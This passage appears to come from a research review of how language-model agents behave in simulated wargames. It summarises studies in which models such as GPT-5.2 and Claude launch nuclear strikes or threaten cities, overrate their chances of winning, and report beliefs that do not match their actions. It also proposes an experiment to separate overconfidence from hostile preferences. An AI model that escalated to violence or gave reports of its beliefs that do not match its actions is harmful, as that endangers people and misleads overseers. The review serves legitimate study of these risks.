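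Claude was far ahead, so a high estimate of its chance of winning could have been reasonable, and a single loss can't show that it was too high. But leads were not very safe in these games. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and 8 ended in a comeback. Numerical estimates from Claude on that turn, and on many turns like it, would have shown whether it allowed for this.

In other passages, agents escalated because they expected to lose. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. When Claude played itself, the side trailing by 3.95 points reasoned that it could not win with conventional forces. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities, and it won the game. Like the player who has fallen behind in the diamond game, an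 agent in this position may do best to escalate even if it correctly estimates that its chance of winning is low.

An agent may also mention overconfidence without acting more carefully. In the same game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics" but threatened the other side's cities that same turn.

### Wars with no winner

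Optimism about victory can't explain the wars in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), because the game has no victory. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The instructions rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst: attacking while the other does nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. If both attack, they both get the third-best outcome, and the game doesn't determine a winner.

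Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models. In the basic version, the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. The other versions had a third agent, a known length of exactly ten rounds, or public messages between the agents.

| Share of games ending in war | Basic | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
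| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The key belief in this game is how likely the other agent is to attack. In a single round, attacking is always better, because it yields the best outcome instead of peace if the other agent holds back, and the third-best outcome instead of the worst if the other agent attacks. An agent has a reason to hold back only if it values the peaceful rounds that might follow.

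Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and an agent expects one more peaceful round if nobody attacks now. If q is the chance that the other agent attacks, doing nothing is worth 6(1 − q) + q points on average and attacking is worth 4(1 − q) + 2q. Doing nothing is better when q is below two thirds. The instructions only ranked the outcomes and did not specify whether rewards from different rounds added up, so agents could reasonably disagree about what to do.

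When agents know the game ends after round ten, attacking is better in that round because no peaceful round can follow. An agent that expects an attack in round ten has no future peace to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction, and Gemini and GPT-5 both used the term in their private reasoning. Even so, 20 of the 80 games with a known end had at least one peaceful round.

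Adding a third agent would raise the number of wars even if each agent were no more likely to attack, because any one of them can start a war. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% in the basic game to 62% with three agents. Some agents reasoned that another agent was more likely to strike first when there were two others.

The timing of the wars makes it doubtful that messages reduced war by helping agents build trust, as Chupilkin concludes. According to the paper, agents could read a message only in the round after it was sent, so they had read nothing from each other when they made their first choice. Yet the whole drop came in that first round, when the number of wars fell from 51 to 33 in 80 games. Only one war started later in each version. The agents must have behaved differently because they knew they could communicate, or because the instructions were worded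 differently.

These wars also don't prove that the agents want to hurt each other. The rules reward striking first and punish being struck, so an agent that cares only about its own result may attack. GPT-5 said it attacked to avoid the worst payoff. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game but always ended up at war when it knew which round was last, which fits a concern for future rewards better than a wish to do harm. But an agent that wanted to hurt its opponent would also attack, so the game can't rule out that motive.

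### How far wording changes the decision to attack

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) held the odds of winning constant and varied the language of the instructions. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Under the rules, a launch would eliminate Beta, which could not retaliate, and Alpha would win immediately. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

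Touchent tested nine models in three situations, with 30 runs in each language. In the first, Alpha held 10% of the resource and Beta held 55%. In the second, each held 30%, and in the third, Alpha held 55% and Beta held 10%. The table shows how often four of the models launched.

| Model | Behind: English, Japanese | Level: English, Japanese | Ahead: English, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
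| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

When the two sides were level, Sonnet launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. A launch was certain to win in both languages, so different estimates of winning probably do not explain the gap. The models' reasoning suggests that it came from how they judged the consequences of a launch. In Japanese, Sonnet wrote about the lives of civilians and the moral consequences of a strike. Among the English runs in which Alpha was ahead, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. But it wrote the reasoning and the decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

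Claude Opus 4.6 launched a strike less often than Sonnet in English. It did so in 90% of runs when a strike was the only way to win, and never otherwise. Attacking guaranteed a win in every situation, but the situations differed in the result Opus could expect without attacking.

The language a model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. With Alpha ahead, Touchent kept the prompt in English but added an instruction telling Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Because both prompts were in English, translation can't explain this gap. That had been a concern in the main experiment, where another Claude model translated the instructions and might have altered their tone. But without the added instruction, Sonnet had launched in only 40% of runs on the English prompt, so telling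 it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs, whatever the language. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when Alpha was already winning. That shows little concern for Beta, but it isn't clear evidence of a wish to harm it, because the rules didn't penalize a launch and GPT-5.2 wrote that a launch would remove the remaining uncertainty.

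Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation by adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They tested Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had given it little safety training, in the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' simulation. They scored a nuclear attack as 60 points and peaceful actions as −2.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
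| None | 6.37 | – |
| A short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Least random answers | 3.33 | 48% |

For the last row, Elbaum and Panter kept the wording the same and lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. This alone cut escalation by almost half, though there is no obvious reason it would change a belief about winning. The most effective wording came close to telling the agents what to do, so it could have worked whether or not they had been overconfident. Each version was run ten times on only one small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

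Wording had a smaller effect in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice in 76 crises, with five options ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased this rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

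Changing the country made a bigger difference. In otherwise identical crises, the rate averaged 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may be reasonable because countries have different nuclear policies. A model could also have estimated worse odds for North Korea in a conventional war, but the benchmark did not measure this.

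Some of the variation occurred even when the wording was identical. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. An experimenter who asks once with a high win estimate and once with a low one could therefore easily mistake random variation for an effect of the estimate.

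Jensen and colleagues sensibly shuffled the order of the options to keep labels from distorting the results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that a model often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when that reply was labeled A, but a lower probability when it was labeled B.

A fixed list of options can also understate how often models would choose to settle. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every option and write their own, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about crises, often combining diplomacy with pressure. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, proposing conditional cooperation every time. The agents in Payne's and Chupilkin's games could not make binding offers of that kind.

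GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied widely. It recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers in the benchmark, used them in 64% of its games in Payne's simulation, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's contest. These figures measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon, but the games also rewarded different outcomes. Touchent's instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory, while the benchmark named no winner.

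Models showed much more restraint in Payne's earlier work than in his simulation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), they chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three English-language diplomatic and military scenarios. Describing the choices in terms of losses made them take more risks, as it does with people. An attack rate from one crisis game is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would attack in another.

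### Odds without attacks, and attacks with given odds

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) comes closest to testing whether win estimates drive attacks. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o-mini to imagine leading a country that was considering an invasion and to answer with a number from 0 (definitely not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The descriptions varied seven factors, each with two possible values. One factor was the advisers' estimate of the chance of a quick victory, which was either at least 70% or at most 30%. The others included public support, expected deaths and economic damage. He ran every combination 100 times in each of five scenarios and collected 64,000 answers.

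A high chance of victory raised the score by about 23 points on average, and strong public support raised it by about 26. Each of the drawbacks, such as heavy military losses, lowered it by 10 points or less. Chupilkin varied the factors independently, so the 23-point increase comes from the stated odds rather than from something that tends to accompany them.

This supports one step in the theory of mutual optimism, that a model is more willing to attack when it sees better odds. The pattern held for most of the models tested, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to invade when the odds were good. The models, all now old, also differed greatly in their average scores, from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

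The experiment can't show that overconfidence causes attacks, because the instructions gave the model its odds. In the debates, models overrated their chances mainly when they had to judge the odds themselves. The experiment also had no opponent who could offer a deal. A higher score means the model was more willing to invade, but it doesn't show whether a good offer would have changed that.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, studied how agents estimate the odds of winning. Four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed 843 invented records of past conflicts, expert opinions and military simulations. They had to estimate an attacker's chance of decisive success and say whether it was above 50%. The correct figure was 58%, but different sources supported different answers, and the agents had to decide how much weight to give each.

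Yang gave the agents the same data each time but changed the names, so that the attacker was China moving against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or an unnamed state against an unnamed island. In separate questions beforehand, the agents had rated Turkey's attack as more likely to succeed. When given the data, they predicted success most often for Turkey and least often for China.

This kind of bias does not necessarily produce mutual optimism. If both governments consulted the same agent about Cyprus, its prior belief would raise Turkey's estimated chance of winning and lower the other side's by the same amount, so the total would stay at 100%. The total could exceed 100% if the two governments used agents with different prior beliefs, or if an agent favored whichever side it was advising. Yang's agents gave estimates, but they worked for neither side and did not decide whether to attack.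 *The Prompt War* includes attacks but lacks the agents' own estimates of their chances of winning.

Economists have simple games that could combine the two. In a Tullock contest, players spend money to improve their odds, like buying more tickets in a raffle. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder takes the prize but everyone pays what they bid. Both games have a real winner, a real cost of competing and a best strategy to compare with what players do. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a review from May 2026, nobody had yet published a comparison of language models and people in either game.

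## How to tell a wrong estimate from a hostile preference

An attack doesn't show whether the attacker expected to win or was willing to pay to hurt its opponent. A single rule covers both causes. A player fights if

(win estimate × prize) − cost + h > settlement

where h is the hostile preference, in the same units as the prize. It is the number of points the player would give up for the sake of fighting. A purely self-interested player has an h of zero.

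Suppose the prize is 100 points, fighting costs each side 20, and the player has an offer of 50. An optimistic player with no hostile preference puts its chance of winning at 75%, so it values fighting at 75 − 20 = 55 points. A hostile player puts its chance at 50% but has a hostile preference, h, worth 25 points, so it also values fighting at 50 − 20 + 25 = 55. Both attack because 55 is more than the 50 they were offered.

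A better forecast would stop the optimistic player from fighting, but not the hostile player. If both believed the odds were 50%, fighting would be worth only 30 points to the optimistic player, which would settle. It would still be worth 55 points to the hostile player, which would attack as before.

### What each cause predicts

An experimenter can also measure h by varying the stated odds and finding the lowest at which a player fights. Under the rule, a player fights when its chance of winning is above (settlement + cost − h) ÷ prize. In the example, this threshold is 70% for a self-interested player and 45% for the hostile one. Each percentage point below 70% corresponds to one point of h.

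Raising the offer or the cost is less informative if the players keep their own win estimates. Both players in the example accept once the offer passes 55, and both stop fighting once the cost passes 25. Extreme values are slightly more informative. For example, winning leaves 80 points after costs, so even a player certain of victory should accept an offer above 80, and no win estimate can explain refusing it. But the hostile player in the example would accept that offer too, so this test detects only very strong hostility.

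Setting both the player's odds of winning and the offer to zero makes the test more sensitive. A player who fights then loses 20 points and cannot win anything. The optimistic player settles once it believes the odds, but the hostile player fights, because it loses 20 points and gets something it values at 25. The opponent also loses 20 points in the fight, the same as its average loss when the odds and the split are both even. A computer should set the offer, since a player might otherwise fight out of anger at being offered nothing.

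The player can also bet on the outcome without fighting. Suppose it can buy a ticket that pays 100 points if its army wins a simulated battle that harms nobody. The optimistic player would pay up to 75 points for the ticket, and the hostile player up to 50.

Risk-seeking can also look like hostility. A risk-seeking player may prefer an even chance of gaining 80 or losing 20 to a certain 50. It would settle if it had no chance of winning, because fighting would then not be a gamble, and it would pay more than 50 for a betting ticket on either army.

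A player may also attack because it fears a first strike, as in Chupilkin's game without a winner. Suppose its chance of winning is 50% if it attacks and 30% if the opponent strikes first. Attacking is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 points, and being attacked is worth 30 − 20 = 10. If the player thinks there is a 60% chance that the opponent will attack, holding back is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 points, which is less than attacking. A settlement that binds both sides removes this reason to fight.

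The table shows what each player would do. The offer is 50 and the cost is 20 unless the test changes them. The risk-seeking and fearful players both correctly put their odds at 50%.

| Test | Optimistic | Hostile | Risk-seeking | Fears a first strike | Status for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the true odds, 50% | Settles | Fights | Fights | Fights | Run in part |
| Find the lowest stated odds at which it fights | 70% | 45% | Below 70% | Below 70% | Run in part |
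| Raise the offer | Accepts above 55 | Accepts above 55 | Accepts if high enough | May keep fighting | Proposal |
| Raise the cost | Stops above 25 | Stops above 25 | Stops if high enough | May keep fighting | Run in part |
| Set the odds and the offer to zero | Settles | Fights | Settles | Settles | Proposal |
| Sell a ticket on its own victory | Pays up to 75 | Pays up to 50 | Pays more than 50 | Pays up to 50 | Run in part |
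| Make the settlement binding | Fights | Fights | Fights | Settles | Proposal |

"Run in part" means that researchers have tried something similar but without a choice between fighting and settling. For example, the debaters learned that their odds were 50% but could not settle, and *The Prompt War* varied the odds and costs of an invasion but included no offers. In the Virginia bargaining game, people did choose between fighting and settling at known odds, and some still fought.

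### Paying for an honest estimate

Several of these tests depend on knowing the player's estimated chance of winning. A player may overstate it to scare the opponent, so the experimenter should keep the estimate private and reward accuracy.

Colzani and Santos-Pinto paid for estimates of quiz rank with a binarized scoring rule, which also works for win estimates. The player states a probability, and a computer calculates its squared error, or Brier score. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the error is no larger than that number, so the chance of getting the prize is 1 minus the squared error. Because there is only one prize, a player does best to maximise this chance, whatever its attitude to risk.

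A player who believes its odds are 50% has a 75% chance of the prize if it reports that belief. If it reports 75% instead, the squared error will be 0.0625 after a win and 0.5625 after a loss. The average is 0.3125, so the chance of the prize falls to about 69%. A player who thinks a bluff would win a better settlement might accept that drop of about six percentage points, so the prize alone is not enough to ensure honest reports.

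If players are paid for accurate estimates, a player about to fight could understate its chance of winning so that it earns something if it loses. The experiment in *S Equilibrium* (2023), with 141 participants, prevented this by randomly choosing to pay for only the game or only the estimate in each round. Paying for estimates may also change how people play. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites an experiment by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel in which payment changed play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it made the players think differently.

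It is unclear whether payment works as an incentive for a language model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. They asked models for medical probabilities with and without an instruction that a scoring rule would judge the answers. The instruction changed the estimates of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 by about as much as asking again did, but it changed those of Llama 4 Scout much more. An experimenter can run the same check on win estimates.

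*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study in which models bet play money, recommends scoring rules over even-odds bets because scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting calibrated probabilities. An even-odds bet shows only which outcome the model rates as more likely.

### When the estimate follows the choice

A player that has decided to attack may raise its win estimate to justify the decision. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) formally models people who adjust later reports to fit earlier ones, and cites an experiment in which people's stated beliefs moved towards their earlier statements.

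Language models show a similar effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let them reconsider. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it.

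The same method would work for attacks. An experimenter could ask some agents to estimate their chance of winning before they choose whether to attack, and ask others afterwards, hiding the choice from half of the second group. If attackers give higher estimates only when they can see that they attacked, they are probably justifying the attack. Hiding the choice is possible only with software agents, because people would remember what they had done.

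An agent asked to estimate its chance of winning before it decides whether to fight may already have effectively made that decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points while it reasoned about moves in a simple maze, and made it choose a move immediately. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also committed to a move in writing, its preference had nearly always settled before then, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

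Stated confidence may measure readiness to act more than belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence without knowing what would come next. Each model then either gave its answer to a user or said "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, which Kumaran read from their output, predicted both about equally well.

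A sincere but inaccurate belief could produce some of this pattern, because a model that acts on its beliefs will also act on the wrong ones. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In a wargame, a high estimate before an attack could similarly reflect an intention to fight more than an expectation of winning.

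One precaution is to get the estimate from a separate copy of the agent. Yamin and colleagues asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. But a separate copy may not hold the same belief as the copy that attacks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between rounds.

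A better method is to let the agent think about the battle, then copy the conversation and ask one copy for its estimate while another keeps playing. Joshi describes MafiaScope, a tool that does this in Mafia, a game of hidden roles, without feeding the answers back into the game. In a wargame, the experimenter could make the copy before the agent learns that it will have to choose between an offer and a fight, so that the copy has no choice to justify when it gives its estimate.

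### Whether models act on the odds they state

An agent may not act on its estimate when deciding whether to attack, even if the estimate is private and honest. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models to forecast real events and then to bet on them at market odds. At most 79% of the time, the models bet on the side that their forecasts favoured, and strong models such as the GPT-4o series often bet against their own forecasts. A sensible model might have moved its forecast part of the way towards the market price after seeing it, but that would not change which side was the better bet.

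When the same models could bet on a fair coin and the market price implied a 25% chance of heads, all but one bet on heads, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount. So a bet on a stated 50% chance should be easier to interpret than a bet on the model's own forecast. Pal and colleagues also found that well-calibrated models were hardly more likely to act on their beliefs, with an average correlation of 0.17.

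Newer models' probability judgements and decisions are more consistent with each other. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions, and tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict all sixteen answers. The number predicted the most capable models' answers with high accuracy. Asking those models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of an estimate based on all their other answers.

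Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 33.3%, or that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win two points if it was right and lose one if it was wrong. The threshold for acting is the same in all three cases. In general, if being right wins r points for each point at risk, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

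Smolin and Wilder estimated each model's actual threshold from how its choices changed with its inferred belief. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to the threshold it was supposed to use in all three versions. Weaker models often had different thresholds for the same decision, and many needed a higher probability to bet. An experimenter who measured a weak model's threshold only in a wargame could therefore mistake the effect of the words "war" and "enemy" for a hostile preference.

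Models may also respond too little to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models gave useful confidence ratings but kept answering questions when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, though they would have scored better by declining. An agent like this would keep attacking as the losses from war grew, so it would look hostile. The best control is a gamble with the same odds and payoffs but no opponent. If the agent also takes the gamble when it shouldn't, we don't need ill will to explain its attacks.

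Telling a model the odds may not be enough, because it may repeat them but act on different ones. Debaters who were told that their chance of winning was 50% gave that estimate on average at the start, but 57% by the end. Suppose an agent secretly believes that its odds are always 25 points better than the stated ones. It will fight at any stated odds above 45%, just as the hostile player does. The ticket can tell the two apart, because at stated odds of 50% the disbelieving agent would pay up to 75 points for it and the hostile one only 50. Settling the fight with a random draw also helps, because the agent then has no reason to think it can outplay the opponent.

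Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of stated beliefs that require no assumptions about a model's preferences. First, as the model's stated probability of an outcome rises, it should shift towards actions that suit that outcome. Second, the model's action should not help predict the outcome once we know the stated probability. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of winning before every battle but attacks in only half of them. If it would win 75% of the battles it chose and 45% of those it avoided, its choices reflected information that its estimates left out.

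The models mostly passed the first test in four medical tasks, but all of them failed the second in every task. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved predictions of the patient's condition by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Passing both tests would not rule out hostility, because a hostile agent that reports its beliefs honestly would pass them. An agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs might also pass.

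An agent may also fail to act on its beliefs or its preferences. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They measure such failures by how much value the model loses compared with the best action given its own beliefs and preferences. Suppose a player with no ill will believes its odds of winning are 50% and fights anyway. Its best action was worth 50 points and fighting was worth 30, so it loses 20 points by this measure.

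To calculate the loss, Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's values from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Their best estimate of these values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in unseen situations, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Inferring hostility from attacks alone would have a similar problem, because any careless attack could be mistaken for a hostile one.

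### Mixed causes

When a player is both optimistic and hostile, correcting its estimate may make the estimate look like the only cause of fighting. Suppose a player with an h of 15 puts its odds at 65%. It rejects the offer of 50 but settles once it learns that the odds are 50%. Measuring its threshold would reveal the hostility, because it fights when the stated odds are above 55%, rather than above the 70% expected without hostility.

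Hostility may also raise a player's win estimate, if a player who wants to fight persuades itself that it will win. To test this, an experimenter could tell some randomly chosen agents that the opponent broke an earlier agreement, and leave the armies unchanged. If those agents give higher win estimates than the rest, the hostility has affected their beliefs. Correcting their estimates might then prevent a fight, even though the overconfidence came from a grudge.

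The role assigned to an agent can have the same effects. An agent told to play a commander who never shows weakness may attack because such a commander would, whatever it believes about the odds. The main experiment should therefore use a neutral role. A separate comparison can show whether a bold role changes the agent's estimate of its chance of winning, its threshold for attacking, or both.

### A complete experiment

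No study published by early December 2026 appears to have combined these tests, so the following experiment is a proposal.

Two copies of one model dispute 100 points, and each loses 20 if they fight. Both read the same description of both armies, so private information can't explain win estimates that add up to more than 100%. The experimenter runs each battle 1,000 times beforehand and keeps only the battles that each side wins about half the time. A computer proposes an even split, and the two agents answer at the same moment. The split is binding if both accept; otherwise they fight, and neither gains an advantage by refusing first.

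The experimenter assigns pairs at random to five treatments:

- **Own judgement.** The agents see only the description of the armies.
- **True odds.** They also learn that each has a 50% chance, and a random draw decides the fight.
- **Inflated odds.** The instructions privately tell each agent that its chance is 75%, though a draw at 50% decides the fight.
- **No opponent.** Each agent chooses between 50 points and an even chance of gaining 80 or losing 20.
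- **Provocation.** The agents use their own judgement, but each reads that the other broke an earlier agreement.

Before an agent sees the offer, software copies its conversation. One copy plays the game. Other copies privately state their chance of winning, the smallest share they would accept, and the most they would pay for a ticket that pays out if they win. The agent's h is the smallest share it would accept, plus 20, minus its estimated chance of winning in percentage points. In some pairs, the playing copy also estimates its chance of winning after it chooses, to check whether it adjusts the estimate to justify its choice.

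With 400 pairs of agents in each treatment, the experiment would detect a fall in the rate of fighting from 30% to 20% about nine times in ten, if the pairs were independent. The pairs in every treatment should cover the same 100 battles, because 400 runs of one battle would show only how the model behaves in that battle. The treatment without an opponent uses 800 single agents.

New agents then choose at stated odds from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. Forty agents choose at each level with an opponent and another 40 without one, for a total of 1,680 choices. Another 400 agents face zero odds and an offer of zero. The experimenter should repeat the whole procedure for each model.

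The smallest share an agent would accept, or the smallest sure payment it would take instead of the gamble, should depend on the cause as follows.

| Cause | Own judgement | True odds | Inflated odds | No opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate (75%) | 55 | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| Hostile preference (h = 25) | 55 | 55 | 80 | 30 |
| Both (65% and h = 15) | 60 | 45 | 70 | 30 |
| Taste for risk | Above 30 | Above 30 | Higher still | Same as with true odds |

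Wrong estimates would be the main cause if the agents' estimates of their chances of winning averaged well above 50%, and if telling them the true odds cut the rate of fighting to the rate at which single agents take the gamble. Telling them inflated odds should then bring the fighting back. To attribute a fight to mutual optimism, the experimenter should also check that the smallest shares the two agents would accept added up to more than 100. Otherwise some other split would have suited both agents, and they fought because the computer proposed only an even one.

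Agents with a hostile preference would keep fighting at the true odds but decline the same gamble without an opponent. They should also pay no more than about 50 points for the ticket, and some should fight even when both the odds and the offer are zero. If provocation raised h but not the win estimates, the grudge would have directly affected the choice to fight. If it raised both, hostility would have caused some of the apparent overconfidence.

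Agents that like risk would take the gamble as readily as they fight, but would do neither when they had no chance of winning. If the agents fought at about the same rate whatever the odds, and took the gamble just as often, neither a win estimate nor a hostile preference would explain their attacks. They might instead have misread the rules or be choosing almost at random.
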